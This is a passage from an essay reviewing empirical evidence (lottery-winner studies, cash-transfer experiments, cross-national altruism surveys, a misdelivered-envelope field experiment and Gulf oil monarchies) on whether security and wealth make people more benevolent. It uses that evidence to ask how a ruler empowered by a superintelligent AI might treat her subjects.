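| Opposition to taxes on capital | +0.044 | 0.013 to 0.075 |
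| Opposition to redistribution | −0.001 | −0.032 to 0.030 |
| Trust in other people | −0.008 | −0.039 to 0.023 |
| Support for taking fewer refugees | +0.006 | −0.023 to 0.035 |
| Support for cutting foreign aid | −0.010 | −0.043 to 0.023 |
| Support for measures towards gender equality | +0.005 | −0.026 to 0.036 |

Only the first result in the table is distinguishable from zero. Winners became more hostile to taxes on wealth, inheritances and real estate, which Sweden had abolished between 2005 and 2008. A person who had won $100,000 might have paid up to $803 a year if the old wealth tax had returned.

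The answers on refugees and foreign aid are especially relevant to benevolence, because the people who would benefit can do nothing for a Swedish lottery winner. Brännlund and colleagues chose the tax and redistribution measures in advance but added these questions, and the one on trust, afterwards. An unplanned analysis deserves more suspicion when it finds an effect than when it finds none, so this is not a serious weakness here. A more important weakness is that a respondent who supports foreign aid is mostly offering other taxpayers' money.

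Brännlund and colleagues also report that winning did not change people's moral values, but this is weak evidence about tolerance. Their measure combines answers on how defensible people find seven kinds of behaviour, including benefit fraud and fare dodging. They built it to test a theory that newly rich people buy more of what they once thought immoral and then relax their standards.

The Swedish study also shows that ordinary comparisons between rich and poor can overstate the effect of money on political opinions. Among respondents who had won little, an extra $10,000 of annual household income was associated with 0.062 standard deviations more opposition to redistribution. Lottery money worth the same amount each year was associated with almost no change (−0.002), and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Something else about richer people must explain much of their opposition.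 Upbringing and genes are likely candidates, since the link between money and political opinions was also weaker in comparisons between twins.

Political ambition gives a similar result. Swedes at the top of the income distribution are almost six times as likely to stand for office as those at the bottom. But in records covering more than 400,000 lottery players, winning money did not make people more likely to stand or to vote. Likewise, a survey that finds secure people more tolerant does not show that security made them so, unless it can separate their security from everything that came with it.

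Winners' hostility to capital taxes seemed to fade with time. Brännlund and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.108 for someone who had only just won, over twice the average. After ten years only about a fifth of a typical prize still appeared in the wealth register, so winners may have minded the taxes less because they had less to lose. The trend could be due to chance (p = 0.088). If it is real, the money changed winners' opinions only where it gave them something to protect, and only while they still had it.

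### Larger prizes and smaller ones

Only eight respondents in the Swedish study had won more than $1 million, so it gives little evidence of what great wealth does. For *Personal Income and Attitudes Toward Redistribution* (2006), Doherty, Gerber and Green interviewed 342 people who had won a lottery in an eastern American state between 1983 and 2000. *The Causal Effects of Wealth on Political Participation and Political Preferences* (Brännlund, Cesarini and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the Swedish study, reports that these American winners' prizes ranged from $48,000 to $15.1 million. Of the prizes won by people who had bought tickets alone, 83 per cent exceeded $1 million. The lottery paid the prizes in annual instalments over twenty years, so many winners had a large guaranteed income.

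The results resemble the Swedish ones. Doherty and colleagues found that bigger winners were more hostile to estate taxes (taxes on what people leave when they die) and marginally more hostile to redistribution. Winning had little effect on their views about inequality in general or the state's role in social insurance. In an excerpt from the article on Econlib, an economics website, the effect of winning came close to statistical significance on only one of four general questions, which asked whether people in high positions have special abilities.

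Even several million dollars did not noticeably change how people thought society should treat its weaker members. The sample was small enough to miss a modest effect, but Herd's argument depends on a larger one, at least eventually.

Powdthavee and Oswald (2014), in *Does Money Make People Right-Wing and Inegalitarian?*, found a much stronger shift in Britain. They used a survey that interviewed the same people every year, so they could compare each person's politics after a larger win and after a smaller one. Of about 9,000 wins, 541 were above £500. On a seven-point scale from very strong support for Labour to very strong support for the Conservatives, these moved people about 0.13 points to the right. Among people who had not favoured the Conservatives a year earlier, nearly 18 per cent of the larger winners switched to them, against 13 per cent of those who had won nothing. Winners also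 became more inclined to think that ordinary people already get a fair share of the nation's wealth.

Most of these prizes were small, which makes the result hard to believe at face value. Brännlund and colleagues estimate that the average win above £500 was about £2,700. Their own estimate for Sweden, which is too small to tell apart from zero, implies that a shift as large as the British one would take a prize of nearly $400,000. They conclude that the British study was underpowered, meaning it had too little data to detect an effect as small as theirs. Underpowered studies that do find an effect tend to exaggerate it, because only an unusually large estimate would stand out from the noise. Powdthavee and Oswald also did not know how many tickets people had bought, though they found that Conservative supporters were no more likely to win larger sums the following year.

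Their theoretical model is useful whatever one thinks of the estimate, because it shows when wealth should make people resent taxes less. A voter chooses between governments in order to maximize

g × v(P) + (1 − g) × u(y(1 − t)),

where P is the amount of public services, y is her income, t is the tax rate, v and u are the satisfaction she gets from services and from her own spending, and g is the weight she places on services. Higher taxes pay for more services.

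Suppose that her income doubles. An extra percentage point of tax now takes twice as many pounds from her. If each pound is worth less than half as much to her as it was before, the larger payment costs her less satisfaction than the smaller one did, and she should move to the left. If each pound is worth more than half as much, she should move to the right. (A footnote in the paper reverses this, but the result follows from its equations.)

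The winners moved to the right, so on this model they were far from satiation. The model predicts the opposite for a satiated ruler, since even an enormous payment would barely reduce her well-being. This is the third route from security to kindness, in which abundance makes generosity a small sacrifice. Lottery studies have not tested it at the level of wealth where it should work. The model also leaves out benevolence. Its voter wants public services for her own use, and a ruler with a superintelligent AI would not need the hospitals that her subjects use.

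### Cash for people on low incomes

Swedes who win a lottery could already count on food and medical care, so a prize may add comfort without much existential security. An American experiment gave money to people who had less of both. *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* reports that a non-profit gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, tax-free, and a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month. The larger payments had no effect on political participation and left political preferences largely unchanged. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* points out that the money did not come from the government, so gratitude to a party or an official should not have affected the results.

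The payments lasted only three years, and the recipients knew they would end. A person who expects to be poor again in thirty months cannot take survival for granted. The experiment is therefore a better test of whether relief from hardship changes adults quickly than of whether permanent security changes them.

*Income Shocks and Intrahousehold Spillovers*, which draws on the same kind of payments, found that recipients in relationships trusted their partners less and were less likely to report being happy together, though the payments did not make households less stable. One possible explanation is that people with their own money depend less on a partner and are more willing to admit doubts. If so, this is a small example of security freeing people to express what they already felt, which may not be affection.

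Few of these studies observed anyone giving money away. *Decreasing Incomes Increase Selfishness* (2021) comes closer, with a laboratory experiment in which students earned wages and then decided how much to share.

The researchers expected falling pay to reduce giving only among people who were already fairly generous, and they concluded that falling pay does make people more selfish. If the same holds in reverse, relief from money worries would restore generosity only in a ruler who once had it. However, the sums were a few euros, and the students whose wages fell were in no danger.

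*Gift Contagion in Online Groups* (2019) examined real gifts between members of online groups in China. A member sends a "red packet" of money, and the others receive random shares of it. Those who drew the largest share, worth 1.16 yuan on average, put 0.082 yuan more into the next packet than the others did. By the packet after that, the difference had shrunk and was no longer statistically significant. Good luck made people a little more generous, but only briefly, and towards a group that had just given them money and could do so again.

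### From a lottery winner to a ruler

A prize of $100,000 spread over twenty years adds about $6,000 a year to a Swede's income, which moves a household up less than ten percentiles in the income distribution. Despite these small gains, the lottery studies are relevant to the politician because she, like the Swedish winners, had enough to eat before her fortunes changed. If more money does little to change the values of people who are already comfortable, we should not expect it to change hers much.

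Besides money, a ruler with nothing to fear gains safety from rivals, assassins and prosecutors, which no lottery offers. Lottery winners also remain subject to the law and to other people's opinion. A man who wins a million dollars and starts to bully his neighbours will lose his friends and may hear from the police. Winners' unchanged questionnaire answers therefore do not show how they would behave if nobody could stop them. Unchecked power might make a person worse even if money alone does not, or it might bring out a kindness that money alone does not.

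Views on taxes are also an imperfect guide to benevolence. A lottery winner may oppose an inheritance tax because she distrusts the government, yet leave half her fortune to a children's hospital. The change in her opinion shows at most that she has become more protective of the money she won. If people treat power in the same way, a new ruler would be most reluctant to give up the control over others that she had gained. This is speculation, since the studies concern money, but it is closer to their one clear finding than the idea that a windfall improves character.

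The best test of Inglehart's theory would follow the winners' children, who grew up with the money while their values were still forming. Brännlund and colleagues traced more than 90,000 children of Swedish lottery players and found that those whose parents had won more were no more likely to vote or stand for office as adults. They did not ask the children about tolerance, trust or giving. Lottery studies have so far provided no evidence about how growing up in security would affect the values of a ruler's heir.

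## Generosity in secure countries and among rich people

Lottery studies mostly recorded winners' opinions, but a landowner can hold tolerant opinions and still let his tenants go hungry. To learn whether security makes people benevolent, researchers have to look at what people do for others. Some have compared countries, and others have compared richer and poorer people within the same country.

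### Altruism across countries

Rhoads and colleagues (2021), in *Global Variation in Subjective Well-Being Predicts Seven Forms of Altruism*, gathered data on seven altruistic behaviours in 48 to 152 countries. They define altruism as improving other people's welfare without getting anything back. The behaviours include charitable giving, helping strangers, donating an organ while alive and treating animals humanely, according to *More Individualism Means More Altruism*, Reason magazine's article on the research. These measures are closer to benevolence than anything in Welzel's index, because organ donors make a real sacrifice and animals can't repay kindness or take revenge for cruelty.

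The seven behaviours tended to go together. They were more common in countries where people were more satisfied with their lives and in countries with more individualist values. Both links remained after Rhoads and colleagues controlled for national wealth, health, education and shared cultural history.

These results count against the fear that people who value their own freedom will neglect others. They are weaker evidence about security itself, since satisfaction predicted altruism even with wealth and health held equal, and a ruler might have every resource and still be miserable. Generosity may also help make some countries contented, since Kushlev (2021) cites research finding that happiness leads people to help others and that helping makes them happier.

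Lost wallets provide a more direct test, because a finder can usually keep one without anybody knowing. The World Happiness Report's *Caring and sharing* notes that people in the Nordic countries return the most. Sweden and Norway are also among the most secure countries in the world and the most accepting of sexual freedom. But the same report shows that people in every region were more likely to help strangers in 2024, after the pandemic, than in 2017–19, by 18 per cent on average. If insecurity reliably made people less kind, helping might have fallen. However, a crisis also leaves more people in need of help, so the increase does not show that insecurity made anyone more caring.

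In *How selfish are self-expression values?* (2010), Welzel compared self-expression values, which some scholars had dismissed as egoism, with the values in Schwartz's survey. He found that they were associated with altruism, especially among those who scored highest, and also with trust in other people and peaceful collective action. Neuroscience News' *Altruism Changing Western Society* describes a later study by Welzel and researchers in Lausanne that linked emancipative values with behaviour that benefits others.

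The tolerant but heartless landowner is therefore probably not typical of people with tolerant values. But the 2010 result is weaker evidence of benevolence than a returned wallet, because telling an interviewer that helping others is important doesn't show that a person actually helps them.

In *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018) measured altruism, trust and several other preferences among 80,000 people in 76 countries, using survey questions they had first checked against behaviour in experiments. The preferences differed substantially between countries but even more within them. Two Swedes with the same welfare state and police force may differ greatly in generosity. Even if national security explained every difference between countries, which it surely does not, more than half of the variation would remain.

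This study and the one by Rhoads and colleagues give different impressions of how much a person's generosity depends on where they live, but they don't contradict each other, because Rhoads and colleagues compared national figures. A ruler's generosity might depend more on what she was like to begin with than on how secure her country was.

### Why national averages can mislead

Inglehart and Welzel warned against assuming that people within a country follow the pattern found between countries, a mistake known as the ecological fallacy. The two patterns can run in opposite directions.

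Suppose researchers give £100 each to three people in a poor country and three in a rich one, and ask how much of it they would donate.

| Country | Incomes | Donations | Average income | Average donation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | £10,000, £20,000, £30,000 | £30, £25, £20 | £20,000 | £25 |
| Rich | £50,000, £60,000, £70,000 | £60, £55, £50 | £60,000 | £55 |

Average giving is £30 higher in the country where average income is £40,000 higher, but within each country, people with £10,000 more income give £5 less. Both patterns could occur if, for example, good public services made everyone in the richer country less anxious, while being better off than one's neighbours made it easier to ignore their troubles.

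If the middle person in the poor country became £40,000 richer while her neighbours' incomes stayed the same, we would predict that she would donate £55 based on the national averages, but £5 based on the pattern within her country. The politician who becomes a post-scarcity ruler is in a similar position, because her security grows while her neighbours' does not. The national averages would be a better guide if the whole country became secure along with her.

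This can happen with real data. Vanags, Cutler and colleagues (2025), in *Greater income and financial well-being are associated with higher prosocial preferences*, analysed the survey that Falk and colleagues used. When they analysed everyone together, regardless of nationality, people with higher incomes were more trusting (a coefficient of 0.038). When they let both the average level of trust and the relationship between income and trust vary by country, people with higher incomes were slightly less trusting (−0.027).

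Both effects are tiny. Trust fell with income in 43 countries and rose with it in 33, a split that could easily be due to chance. The safest conclusion is that income has no consistent relationship with trust within countries, even though rich countries tend to have higher trust.

### Income and giving within countries

Generosity does not show the same reversal. Vanags and colleagues found that, among people of similar age, health and cognitive ability, those with higher incomes were more willing to give to good causes and more likely to have donated money, volunteered or helped a stranger in the past month. People with higher incomes were more likely to donate in 52 of 57 countries, and more likely to help strangers in 48.

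If, for example, 30 per cent of people on an average income donated in a given month, the results imply that about 40 per cent of people one standard deviation higher on the income scale would do so. If 20 per cent of the average-income group volunteered, about 22 per cent of the higher-income group would, and if half helped a stranger, about 56 per cent would.

Income was more strongly linked to giving money than to volunteering or helping, as one would expect if money matters less to people who have more of it. That difference alone would not show that richer people care more about others. But richer people also reported giving more of the help that takes time, so money mattering less to them can't be the whole explanation unless their time matters less to them too.

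Vanags and colleagues also used four questions about how people felt about their own finances, which are closer to Inglehart's *sense* of security than income is. People who felt well off scored higher on all seven measures of prosociality, including trust, and were more likely to donate in each of the 59 countries with data. The researchers had expected these people to be less prosocial.

In the richest countries, feeling well off made less difference to donating, volunteering and helping, because people who felt less well off did more of all three than their counterparts elsewhere. This fits Alexander and colleagues' argument that shared conditions matter more than private ones. It also suggests that a secure society would improve the behaviour of people near the bottom more than that of its ruler.

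The results for real hardship fit the theory less well. Vanags and colleagues looked separately at people who had been unable to afford food or shelter at some point in the previous year. After controlling for income, these people donated less money, but they volunteered more, helped strangers more and were more trusting. They may have little to give except time, and may know better than most people what it is like to need help.

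Earlier research is mixed. Vanags and colleagues cite a review in which hunger and thirst made people more prosocial but shortage of money did not. They also cite a study in which people who had experienced hardship in childhood volunteered less. The hunger finding contrasts with Inglehart's example of a starving conscientious objector who lost interest in welfare work. The volunteering finding fits the socialization hypothesis and gives some reason to hope that an heir who grows up in comfort would be generous.

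These findings come from a survey that asked people about their own good deeds at one point in time. Vanags and colleagues acknowledge that generosity may help people earn more, for instance because employers value people who cooperate. Richer respondents may also feel more pressure to claim that they give. Secretly observing whether rich and poor people do the same favour would avoid at least the second problem.

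### Do rich people behave worse?

For some years, the best-known psychological research on class suggested that higher status made people worse. Korndörfer, Egloff and Schmukle (2015) tested the reasoning behind this view in *A Large Scale Test of the Effect of Social Class*. The reasoning is that people with little money depend on others because they live in more threatening surroundings and cannot buy their way out of trouble, which makes them pay more attention to other people, become more compassionate and help more.

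On this account, insecurity makes people kind. A ruler who needed nobody would have no reason to notice how others felt and might gradually lose the ability.

Paul Piff and four co-authors supported the theory with seven studies in *Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior* (2012). According to the summary in *A 4-study replication of the moderating effects of greed on socioeconomic status* (Balakrishnan, Palma and colleagues, 2017), higher-status people were more likely to break traffic laws, take valued goods, lie in negotiations and cheat to improve their chances of winning. In the seventh study, Piff's team prompted some participants to think about the benefits of greed. In this group, low-status people were as inclined to behave unethically as high-status people. The class difference may therefore have come from attitudes to greed, which a ruler's upbringing and advisers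 could influence.

Traffic violations by drivers of expensive cars are weaker evidence that rich people are selfish than they seemed. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop (2021), in *Higher socioeconomic status does not predict decreased prosocial behavior*, point out that a rich driver can pay a fine more easily, so his willingness to risk one does not show that he cares less about other people. They add that a car's price is an imprecise measure of its driver's wealth.

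Many of the samples were also small. The study of lying in negotiations had 108 participants. Batruch, Sommet and Autin (2025) calculate in *Advancing the psychology of social class with large-scale replications in four countries* that a study of this size would detect a small effect only 18 per cent of the time and a medium one 55 per cent. They repeated the study as part of a project with 33,536 participants in the United States, France, Switzerland and India. Higher-class people were slightly less willing to deceive the other side in the American, French and Indian samples, and there was no clear difference in Switzerland. The negotiation was imaginary, as in the original.

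Batruch and colleagues also tested the claim that higher-class people are generous mainly when others can see them. Participants decided, either publicly or in private, how many tickets to give away. There was no detectable class difference in how much being watched affected giving. If richer people were generous only for the sake of their reputations, we could expect little generosity from a ruler who could ignore hers.

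Some of the less flattering results held up. People of higher class scored higher on entitlement, the feeling that one deserves more than others, in the United States, India and France, but not in Switzerland. The effect sizes, which can be read roughly as correlations, were 0.25, 0.17 and 0.11 respectively. The pattern for narcissism was similar. Batruch and colleagues conclude that higher-class people seem more oriented both towards themselves and towards others, whereas the older theory assumed that more of one meant less of the other. Entitlement may do limited harm in a person who must get along with colleagues and obey the law, but it would be more dangerous in someone who could take whatever she thought she deserved.

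Large surveys had already cast doubt on the idea that rich people are less generous. Korndörfer and colleagues used mostly German and American survey panels and found that higher-class people generally gave, volunteered, helped and trusted more. *Does economic inequality moderate the effect of class on prosocial behavior?* notes that these people even gave a larger percentage of their incomes to charity. It also describes a European experiment in which doctors gave more to anonymous strangers than nurses did.

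Researchers have tried to reconcile the two sets of findings by asking whether rich people are less generous where inequality is greater. The answer matters to the politician's subjects, since no society could be more unequal than theirs. Stéphane Côté and two colleagues reported in 2015 that high inequality made people with higher incomes less generous. But *Higher income individuals are more generous when local economic inequality is high* reached the opposite conclusion, and a third team found no evidence of an effect. These studies provide no firm basis for predicting how extreme inequality would affect a ruler's generosity.

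In most of these comparisons, giving the same amount is a smaller sacrifice for the richer person. A doctor who gives away ten euros misses the money less than a nurse would, so the doctors' larger gifts do not prove that they care more about others. To compare how much people care, researchers need a favour that is about as big a sacrifice for rich people as for poor people.

### The misdelivered envelopes

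Andreoni and colleagues studied such a favour in a Dutch city. In late 2013, someone in a postal uniform put envelopes addressed to a man named Joost into the wrong letterboxes. Each envelope was partly transparent and held a handwritten card from Joost's grandfather with a gift of €5 or €20. A household could return one by dropping it into a public mailbox, which people surveyed later thought would take about three minutes. Households faced no consequences for keeping an envelope and didn't know they were in an experiment.

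The 180 rich households lived in or near houses that sold for at least €750,000. The 180 poor households rented some of the cheapest social housing in the city. Official records later showed that wealth averaged about €2.5 million among the rich households and about €27,000 among the poor ones, compared with a Dutch average of €157,000.

Half of the envelopes held a banknote, and the others held a bank-transfer card, a payment order that only Joost could use. Keeping a card saved a household time but brought it no money, so with these envelopes money should not have tempted the poor more than the rich. In a further test, the researchers offered 45 rich and 45 poor households €20 for posting an envelope, supposedly for a study of the postal service, to measure how readily people did the same chore for their own benefit.

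| Envelope | Rich households | Poor households |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer card for Joost | 86% returned | 48% returned |
| Cash for Joost | 77% returned | 28% returned |
| €20 for the household itself | 69% posted | 60% posted |

Overall, the rich returned 81 per cent of Joost's envelopes and the poor returned 38 per cent. The rich were also more willing to post a letter for a stranger than to post one to earn €20 for themselves, presumably because another €20 made little difference to them.

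Andreoni and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations. Postal workers were not stealing the envelopes, since all but one of the 85 that the researchers posted themselves arrived. In a survey of social-housing tenants, 89 per cent knew how to return a misdelivered letter. Poor households still returned only 53 per cent of the envelopes when the card described Joost as struggling with his bills, which is not significantly more than before. Their low return rate was therefore not explained by a belief that Joost, who lived in a middle-class area, did not need their help.

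Poor households returned fewer transfer cards as the month went on, and the fewest just before their next wages or benefits arrived. Rich households showed no such decline. The poor presumably cared no less about strangers in the fourth week than in the first, so the most likely explanation is that worry about money made them less likely to get around to a small favour.

An earlier version of the work, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop (2017), in *Are the rich more selfish than the poor*, used this pattern to separate financial pressure from concern for others. In slightly simplified notation, a household returns a transfer card when

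a − p(t + 1) > 0.

Here a is the household's underlying willingness to do the favour, t is the number of weeks since payday (from 0 to 3), and p is the pressure that each week adds. For cash there is another term, n, for the benefit of keeping the money after subtracting any guilt. The condition becomes

a − n − q(t + 1) > 0,

where q is the weekly pressure in the case of cash. Households also differ in ways that the model treats as chance, so a higher value on the left means a higher probability of return.

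For the poor, the researchers estimated a at 0.850 and p at 0.447. The left side of the first condition is therefore 0.403 in the week of payday, which corresponds to a return rate of about 66 per cent, and −0.938 three weeks later, or about 17 per cent. With no financial pressure it would be 0.850, or about 80 per cent. For the rich, they estimated a at 0.776, or about 78 per cent. The benefit of keeping cash, n, was large for the poor (1.461) and close to zero for the rich.

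In 2017, Andreoni and colleagues concluded that the rich and the poor cared equally about others, and that each group would probably behave like the other if they changed places. If so, relief from want could improve people's conduct without changing their values.

The estimate that the poor would return 80 per cent without financial pressure extrapolates beyond the data, because no poor household in the model was ever free of that pressure, even on payday. The estimates are also imprecise. At that rate for the poor, the margin of error allows a figure for the rich anywhere from about 51 to 94 per cent. Returns of cash by the poor also did not fall during the month, although one might expect financial pressure to matter at least as much when there was money to keep. Andreoni and colleagues suggest that people gave returning cash a higher priority because losing it is more serious than losing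 a replaceable transfer card. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

In their 2021 article, the researchers are more cautious. For their main regression, they assume that pressure affected both kinds of envelope in the same way, and they estimate that poor households became 8 percentage points less likely to return one with each week that passed. After adjusting for this and the distance to a mailbox, they found that rich households were still 31 points more likely to return a transfer card. They say that wealth, education or social status could explain the remaining gap, but that they cannot tell which from their data.

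Education may explain some of the apparent effect of wealth on generosity, just as Duch and Taylor thought it explained much of what Inglehart attributed to security. The 2017 paper has schooling data for about a third of the households. Among the least educated, the rich returned 77 per cent of the envelopes and the poor 42 per cent. Among the most educated, the figures were 88 and 86 per cent, but the last figure comes from only fourteen households, so it is weak evidence. However, *Educational attainment is associated with unconditional helping behaviour*, which also used lost letters, found that the helpfulness of different suburbs depended on residents' education and occupations and had no consistent link with their economic resources.

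### Small favours and large sacrifices

The envelope experiment is some of the best behavioural evidence that security is associated with kindness, because it measured what people did for a stranger who could neither reward nor punish them, when they thought nobody was watching. But helping took only three minutes, which is a very small sacrifice under a strict definition of benevolence.

It is also unclear how much the households were thinking of Joost. Neither the rich nor the poor were more likely to return €20 than €5, which the 2017 paper cites as evidence that concern for his welfare did not motivate them. They may simply have believed that one should not keep other people's post. That belief is valuable, but it depends on a rule that most people in the Netherlands accept, and a ruler who makes the rules might not feel bound by it.

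The results are also better evidence about escaping poverty than about becoming richer still. Financial pressure may keep people from small kindnesses, but the politician was probably free of it even before she had her AI, like the rich households whose behaviour did not change between paydays. Removing other pressures, such as the fear of losing an election or being assassinated, might leave her with more attention for other people, but we can't tell from this experiment.

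Whether rich Americans are more generous than poor ones depends on how generosity is measured. According to figures in the 2017 paper, 91 per cent of households with incomes above $200,000 give to charity, compared with 30 per cent of those below $15,000. But among households that give, the poorer ones donate 3.6 per cent of their income and the richer ones 1.8 per cent. At these rates, a family with an income of $15,000 gives $540 and one with $200,000 gives $3,600. The richer family's gift does more good, but the poorer family probably has to go without something to make its gift.

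Two gifts from the 1990s are a more extreme example. The billionaire Walter Annenberg gave $120 million to the University of Pennsylvania, and Oseola McCarty, an elderly woman who had washed other people's clothes all her life, gave $150,000 to the University of Southern Mississippi. Andreoni and colleagues note that her gift overshadowed his. Annenberg gave 800 times as much, but McCarty clearly gave up more, since his gift was at most 12 per cent of his fortune.

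Very rich people seem to take some account of need. Andreoni and colleagues mention an experiment in which Dutch millionaires chose how much money to share with another person and gave more to non-millionaires than to other millionaires. Everyone would be poorer than the post-scarcity ruler, so a similar habit could make her generous to all her subjects. If she gave as Annenberg did, they might be very well provided for, but to give as McCarty did, she would have to part with something she would miss, such as some of her power over them.

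## Oil-rich monarchies

Some rulers already depend on their subjects almost as little as the politician with her AI would, because their countries export oil or gas. A government funded by taxes needs people who will work and pay them. Political scientists call a country a rentier state when its government earns most of its revenue by selling a natural resource abroad and distributes part of it to citizens. Giacomo Luciani, a leading theorist of such states, called their regimes "financially independent of society" and therefore unaccountable, according to the online magazine Fair Observer.

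Brunei, Qatar, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) are oil-rich monarchies. Most of their citizens have grown up without material want, so Inglehart's theory predicts that they will give tolerant answers in surveys. Their rulers are rich enough to be kind, even to people who cannot put pressure on them.

### Survey scores in the Gulf

Kassomeh and Qanas (2021) report that income per person in one Gulf country rose from $28,400 in 2002 to $61,180 in 2019, among the highest in the world. Averages like this include foreign workers, who usually earn much less than citizens. Citizens' income is two or even three times the average.

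Watson, Welander and colleagues (2017), in *The MENA Report on Values and Social Norms*, calculated emancipative values for twelve Middle Eastern and North African countries that the World Values Survey covered between 2010 and 2014. Their questions on gender equality differ slightly from Welzel's. The table shows the scores for six of these countries on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Country | Income per person | Whole index | Personal autonomy | Gender equality | Sexual freedom |
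|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qatar | Very high | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| Kuwait | Very high | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Lebanon | Middle | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| Morocco | Middle | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| Jordan | Middle | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Yemen | Low | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Qatar was many times richer than Morocco but scored lower, and only slightly above Yemen. It scored below Yemen on sexual freedom, but Qataris supported people's voice more than Yemenis or Moroccans did (0.26, against 0.15 and 0.20). Kuwait has no score for voice, and its overall figure matches the average of the other three components. Voice scores were low across the region, so including one would probably have lowered Kuwait's overall figure a little.

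Small differences between these countries mean little, because Sokolov has doubts about the index and its sexual-freedom questions fit poorly in several Muslim-majority countries. But no plausible correction would close the gap between Qatar, at 0.13 on sexual freedom, and Norway, at 0.69. A newer measure, charted in the World Values Survey's *Individualism*, shows a similar pattern. Qatar scores 31 and Kuwait 37, close to Yemen and Bangladesh at 30 and far below France at 65 and Iceland at 74.

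Younger citizens are not clearly more liberal either. The essay *Has prosperity fuelled secular liberalism* describes a telephone survey of 1,050 adult Kuwaiti citizens, in which 49 per cent of men thought violence against women who had committed adultery was justified, and 33 per cent thought the law should allow it. Support was highest among the young. Kuwait was already rich when many of their parents were children, so the socialization hypothesis might predict only a small difference between the generations, but it would not predict that the young would support such violence more.

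### Whether oil wealth is an exception

Inglehart and Welzel attributed changes in values to longer education, more access to information and more specialized jobs, as well as to security and knowledge work, according to *Modernization, Culture Change and Democracy*, a review of their 2005 book.

Suppose two countries have the same income. In one, people became rich by working in laboratories, law firms and software companies, where they make decisions all day. In the other, the state sells gas, gives citizens secure government jobs and hires foreigners for much of the remaining work. People in both can take survival for granted, but those in the first have had much more practice thinking for themselves.

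The political scientist Michael Ross considered a similar exception for democracy. Governments tend to become more democratic as incomes rise, but some scholars believed that this effect shrinks or disappears when the income comes from oil. Ross later argued in *Oil, Islam, and Women* that oil production also keeps women out of paid work, which reduces their political influence and allows patriarchal norms and laws to survive. In his view, oil rather than Islam is the main reason women in the Middle East have made less progress towards equality.

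The exception for oil-rich countries can be tested, which matters because Inglehart's theory would be impossible to refute if his supporters could invoke the exception whenever a rich country turned out to be conservative. If the exception is right, countries that had good schools and varied jobs before they found oil should resemble other rich countries, as Norway does. Gulf citizens who take up demanding work should become more liberal than those who do not. At the same level of income, people in countries that live off oil should be less tolerant than people elsewhere.

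In *Exploring the Unknown*, Inglehart and Welzel (2011) used a simple model to predict where 80 societies should stand on the two main dimensions of values in their theory, then checked the predictions against the surveys. The predictions could have failed, which answers the objection that the theory can fit any result. However, their wider theory also gives a large role to religious tradition and colonial history, and the more a prediction relies on those, the less evidence its success provides about the effect of security.

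Norris (2011), in *Mecca or oil?*, tested whether people in oil-producing countries hold more traditional values, using surveys of 75 to 83 societies from 1995 to 2007. When she compared countries with similar national incomes and people with similar education, religiosity and employment, greater oil revenue per person was associated with slightly *more* liberal attitudes to gender and sexuality. Living in a predominantly Muslim society was the strongest predictor of traditional views on gender equality, and personal religiosity mattered more for views on sex.

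This result is weaker evidence against the oil exception than it first appears, because Norris's model held education and employment equal, and oil is supposed to work through both. If oil keeps women at home and staying at home makes people more conservative, a comparison of women who all have jobs will miss the effect. People in paid work were more liberal, as Ross would expect. Norris's simpler averages also suggest that oil has some effect. On a 100-point scale of support for gender equality, Muslim and non-Muslim societies were about 10 points apart where there was little oil and 25 points apart where there was a lot. Oil made no difference on sexual attitudes.

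She is more persuasive about Ross's evidence. Much of the link he found between oil and women's status in the Middle East seems to depend on Qatar, Kuwait and the UAE. And most Saudis with jobs do not work in the oil industry, since nearly three-quarters of the country's workforce is in services. Menaldo questions whether oil does such harm at all. He argues that countries with weak institutions come to rely on natural resources, and that observers then blame the resources for problems the institutions caused.

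Religion is therefore a serious rival explanation for the Gulf's low scores, but rulers influence it. *How Polities Shape Support for Gender Equality and Religiosity's Impact* presents evidence that people in Arab countries engage with less patriarchal interpretations of Islam when governments do not ban them. *Oil and Islam in the Gulf* notes that Gulf states spent oil revenue on encouraging radical Islamist movements, and that Saudi Arabia and the UAE more recently used it to suppress the Muslim Brotherhood. Rulers with plenty of money can choose which beliefs to promote, and several in the Gulf chose intolerant ones.

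Even if oil wealth really is an exception, it does not help Herd's case. His ruler would get her wealth from a machine, much as a Gulf treasury gets it from a gas field. If security changes people's values only when they also have to learn and work, we should not expect it to change her values.

### Generosity to citizens and to migrants

Being able to afford generosity is not enough to make a ruler generous. According to *From rents to welfare* (2023), Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and both had long-serving autocrats. Oman's government provided generous welfare, while Equatorial Guinea's neglected its people, even though both could afford to be about equally generous.

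From a case study of Oman in the 1960s and 1970s, the researchers argue that rulers of oil states spend on welfare out of fear, to win people over when a movement threatens to overthrow the whole system. They then tested this on countries around the world. One of their methods, synthetic control, compares each threatened country with a weighted mix of similar countries that faced no such threat. Subversion improved long-term welfare only in oil-rich countries, and apparently only when the rebels wanted to take over the central government.

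This finding counts against the expectation that safety would make a post-scarcity ruler generous, because fear can lead rulers to build clinics as well as to kill people. It is an average and does not show that a ruler with nothing to fear would give nothing, but it suggests that some of the generosity of existing oil states came from fear, which such a ruler would lack.

Kuwait suggests that a rich government can also tolerate opposition. Oil rose from under $30 a barrel in most of 2003 to well over $100 in 2008, and al Khouri (2008) wrote that Kuwait should by then have been sinking deeper into autocracy but was not. Kuwait has been a weaker exception since May 2024, when its emir dissolved the elected parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years.

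The treatment of foreign workers is a better test of benevolence than the treatment of citizens, because foreigners have little leverage. They make up more than 80 per cent of the population in Qatar and the UAE, according to Kassomeh and Qanas, and a majority in Kuwait and Bahrain. They usually earn less than citizens, which makes citizenship more valuable. Under the *kafala* sponsorship system, which Gulf governments have begun to reform, a worker's position in the country depends on an employer.

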